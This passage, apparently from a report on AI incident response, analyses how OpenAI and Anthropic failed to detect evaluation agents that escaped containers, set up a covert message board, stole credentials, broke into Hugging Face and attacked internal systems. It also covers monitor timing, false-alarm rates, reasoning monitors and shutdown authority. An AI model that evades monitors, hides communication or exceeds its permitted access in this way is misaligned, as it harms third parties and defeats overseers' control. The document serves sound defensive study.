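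Usage counters for individual agents miss work that other parts of the system do for those agents, as the container experiments showed. OpenAI's message board was on a shared service, so each agent's own usage may have looked ordinary even though the service's total would not have. By 20 July, two weeks after OpenAI rebuilt the service, the part that held the main board contained about 20 million files and directories. Counting new entries should have revealed the problem within a day or two. But no usage counter can distinguish a stolen password from any other hundred bytes of data.

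### What OpenAI saw and what it did

Agents on OpenAI's systems posted their first message on 12 May. The alert that uncovered the whole incident came 68 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message-board post | Nothing reported | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The training and evaluation work went on |
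| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | An alert, which staff traced to the evaluation and the message board | Let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails | An alert, then evidence that someone had gained administrator control | Rebuilt the service and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new board, reach the internet and collect credentials | No alert reported | Nothing |
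| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No alert reported | Nothing |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | Began stopping the runs that afternoon |

Between 8 and 13 July, the main failure was in detection. OpenAI reports no alert in that period, even though agents had broken out of two containers and reached the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

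The earlier failures had more to do with the response. A team at OpenAI had seen the message board and the internet access more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The staff who investigated the June alert understood that agents were using the package service to communicate and reach other machines. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the incident as a break-in to one service, repaired that service and let the evaluations resume.

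Someone needed to connect the three warnings and have the authority to stop the evaluation. More sensors would not have solved this problem. OpenAI now plans to define in advance which kinds of agent behaviour staff must report and which teams must respond.

Anthropic's incidents were failures of detection. The earliest took place in January, and the company found it in August. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even a random 5% sample of the runs would have had only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of including at least one of the six bad runs found in the first search. According to Anthropic, each run involved in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have left time to intervene.

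### How fast a response has to be

A monitor prevents a harm only if the whole response is faster than the agent:

time to notice + time to decide + time to shut down < time the agent needs

OpenAI has failed at detecting an attack, deciding to stop a run, and shutting down a model. It did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. After the June alert, it decided not to stop the run. In September, its monitoring quickly flagged an escaped model, but the automatic shutdown failed.

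Under OpenAI's new rule, monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In July, OpenAI's agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face worker to controlling parts of several clusters, so a response within an hour would have stopped them long before they got that far.

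The rule would also have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and gained root on the host at 15:59. A pause at 12:33 would have come before both.

But 30 minutes is too long for some harms. On 11 July, agents first got secret data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and within 26 minutes live credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. To stop harms that quick, a monitor has to check actions before they happen. Anthropic has built a classifier that does this in its hacking evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

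### The arithmetic of false alarms

Monitors are harder to use when the behaviour they look for is rare. Let *p* be the share of runs with a real problem, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is:

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless runs. If each incident counts as one case, the monitor raises about 141 false alarms for 3 real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. (One of the incidents involved four runs. Counting all six bad runs would double the share to about 4%.)

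The next table keeps the 99% catch rate and changes the rate of false alarms.

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 1.4 | 68% |

Reducing false alarms changes these figures a great deal, while catching the last 1% of real cases would hardly change them. Fewer false alarms also matter because people who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss real ones. In a related case at Anthropic, automatic monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

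A second monitor can check the alarms from the first. If it catches 99% of real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of false ones, the 141 false alarms fall to one or two, and the pair still catches about 98% of real cases. This assumes that the two make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both are similar models reading the same text. Anthropic used two stages when it widened its search to 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

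False alarms are a much smaller problem when bad behaviour is common. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and about 1,200 used the message board. If there were 30,000 agents, the same monitor would have flagged about 1,190 of those users and raised 29 false alarms. Rarity therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to notice the board.

The disruption from a false alarm also depends on the response. Pausing one run in a thousand for half an hour disrupts little work, so a program can do it without human approval. Stopping every evaluation in the company is much more disruptive, and an operator would want stronger evidence first, such as the use of a decoy credential or the same alarm in many runs.

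### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. This can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, whereas a network sensor can detect activity only once there is traffic. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in the July evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

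That estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, and then did it anyway. But the estimate comes from a system that OpenAI tested after the incident, when it knew what to look for and had improved its monitors' ability to find these behaviours. Paging the people on call would also have helped only if they had stopped the run, which they had not done in June.

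Anthropic tested its reasoning monitors on its own incidents. They caught all but one, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. They missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An alarm from a reasoning monitor is still worth acting on, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so operators still need the sensors that record what agents do.

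OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its own incident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and added real-time monitoring before resuming them.

### Who may stop a run

In June, the people on call had to decide whether there was a good enough reason to stop the evaluation, but under OpenAI's new rule they need a good reason to let it continue. Anyone paged about the most serious alerts can end the experiment. The company is also building a system that stops an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. It plans to specify separately who can approve a restart, which is sensible because a team waiting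 for results has a reason to restart too soon.

A shutdown also has to reach everything that is running. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of agent-created containers and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the attack was shut down, but six days later the company found another version still running. OpenAI is now developing tools that can find and stop every run of a given model or task. The tools will require an accurate list of what is running, and the agents must not be able to change it.

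When a stop begins, Tracekit Box cuts off the network first, so the agent can't use the last few seconds to send data out. It can also pause a VM instead of destroying it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum noted that a hypervisor can save a compromised machine's complete state for investigators, including the memory contents that would be lost if the operator switched the machine off.

Outside auditors can check whether a company's account of an incident is right, but the company usually decides how much they see. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI without payment. They received transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and OpenAI provided more data when asked. However, they could not search its systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Their agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so they did not assess why the warnings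 in May and June failed to stop the agents.

Anthropic has given METR broader terms for its review of the Claude incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Preparing for the review was itself useful, because Anthropic discovered the runs its first search had missed, including the January incident, while collecting transcripts for METR.
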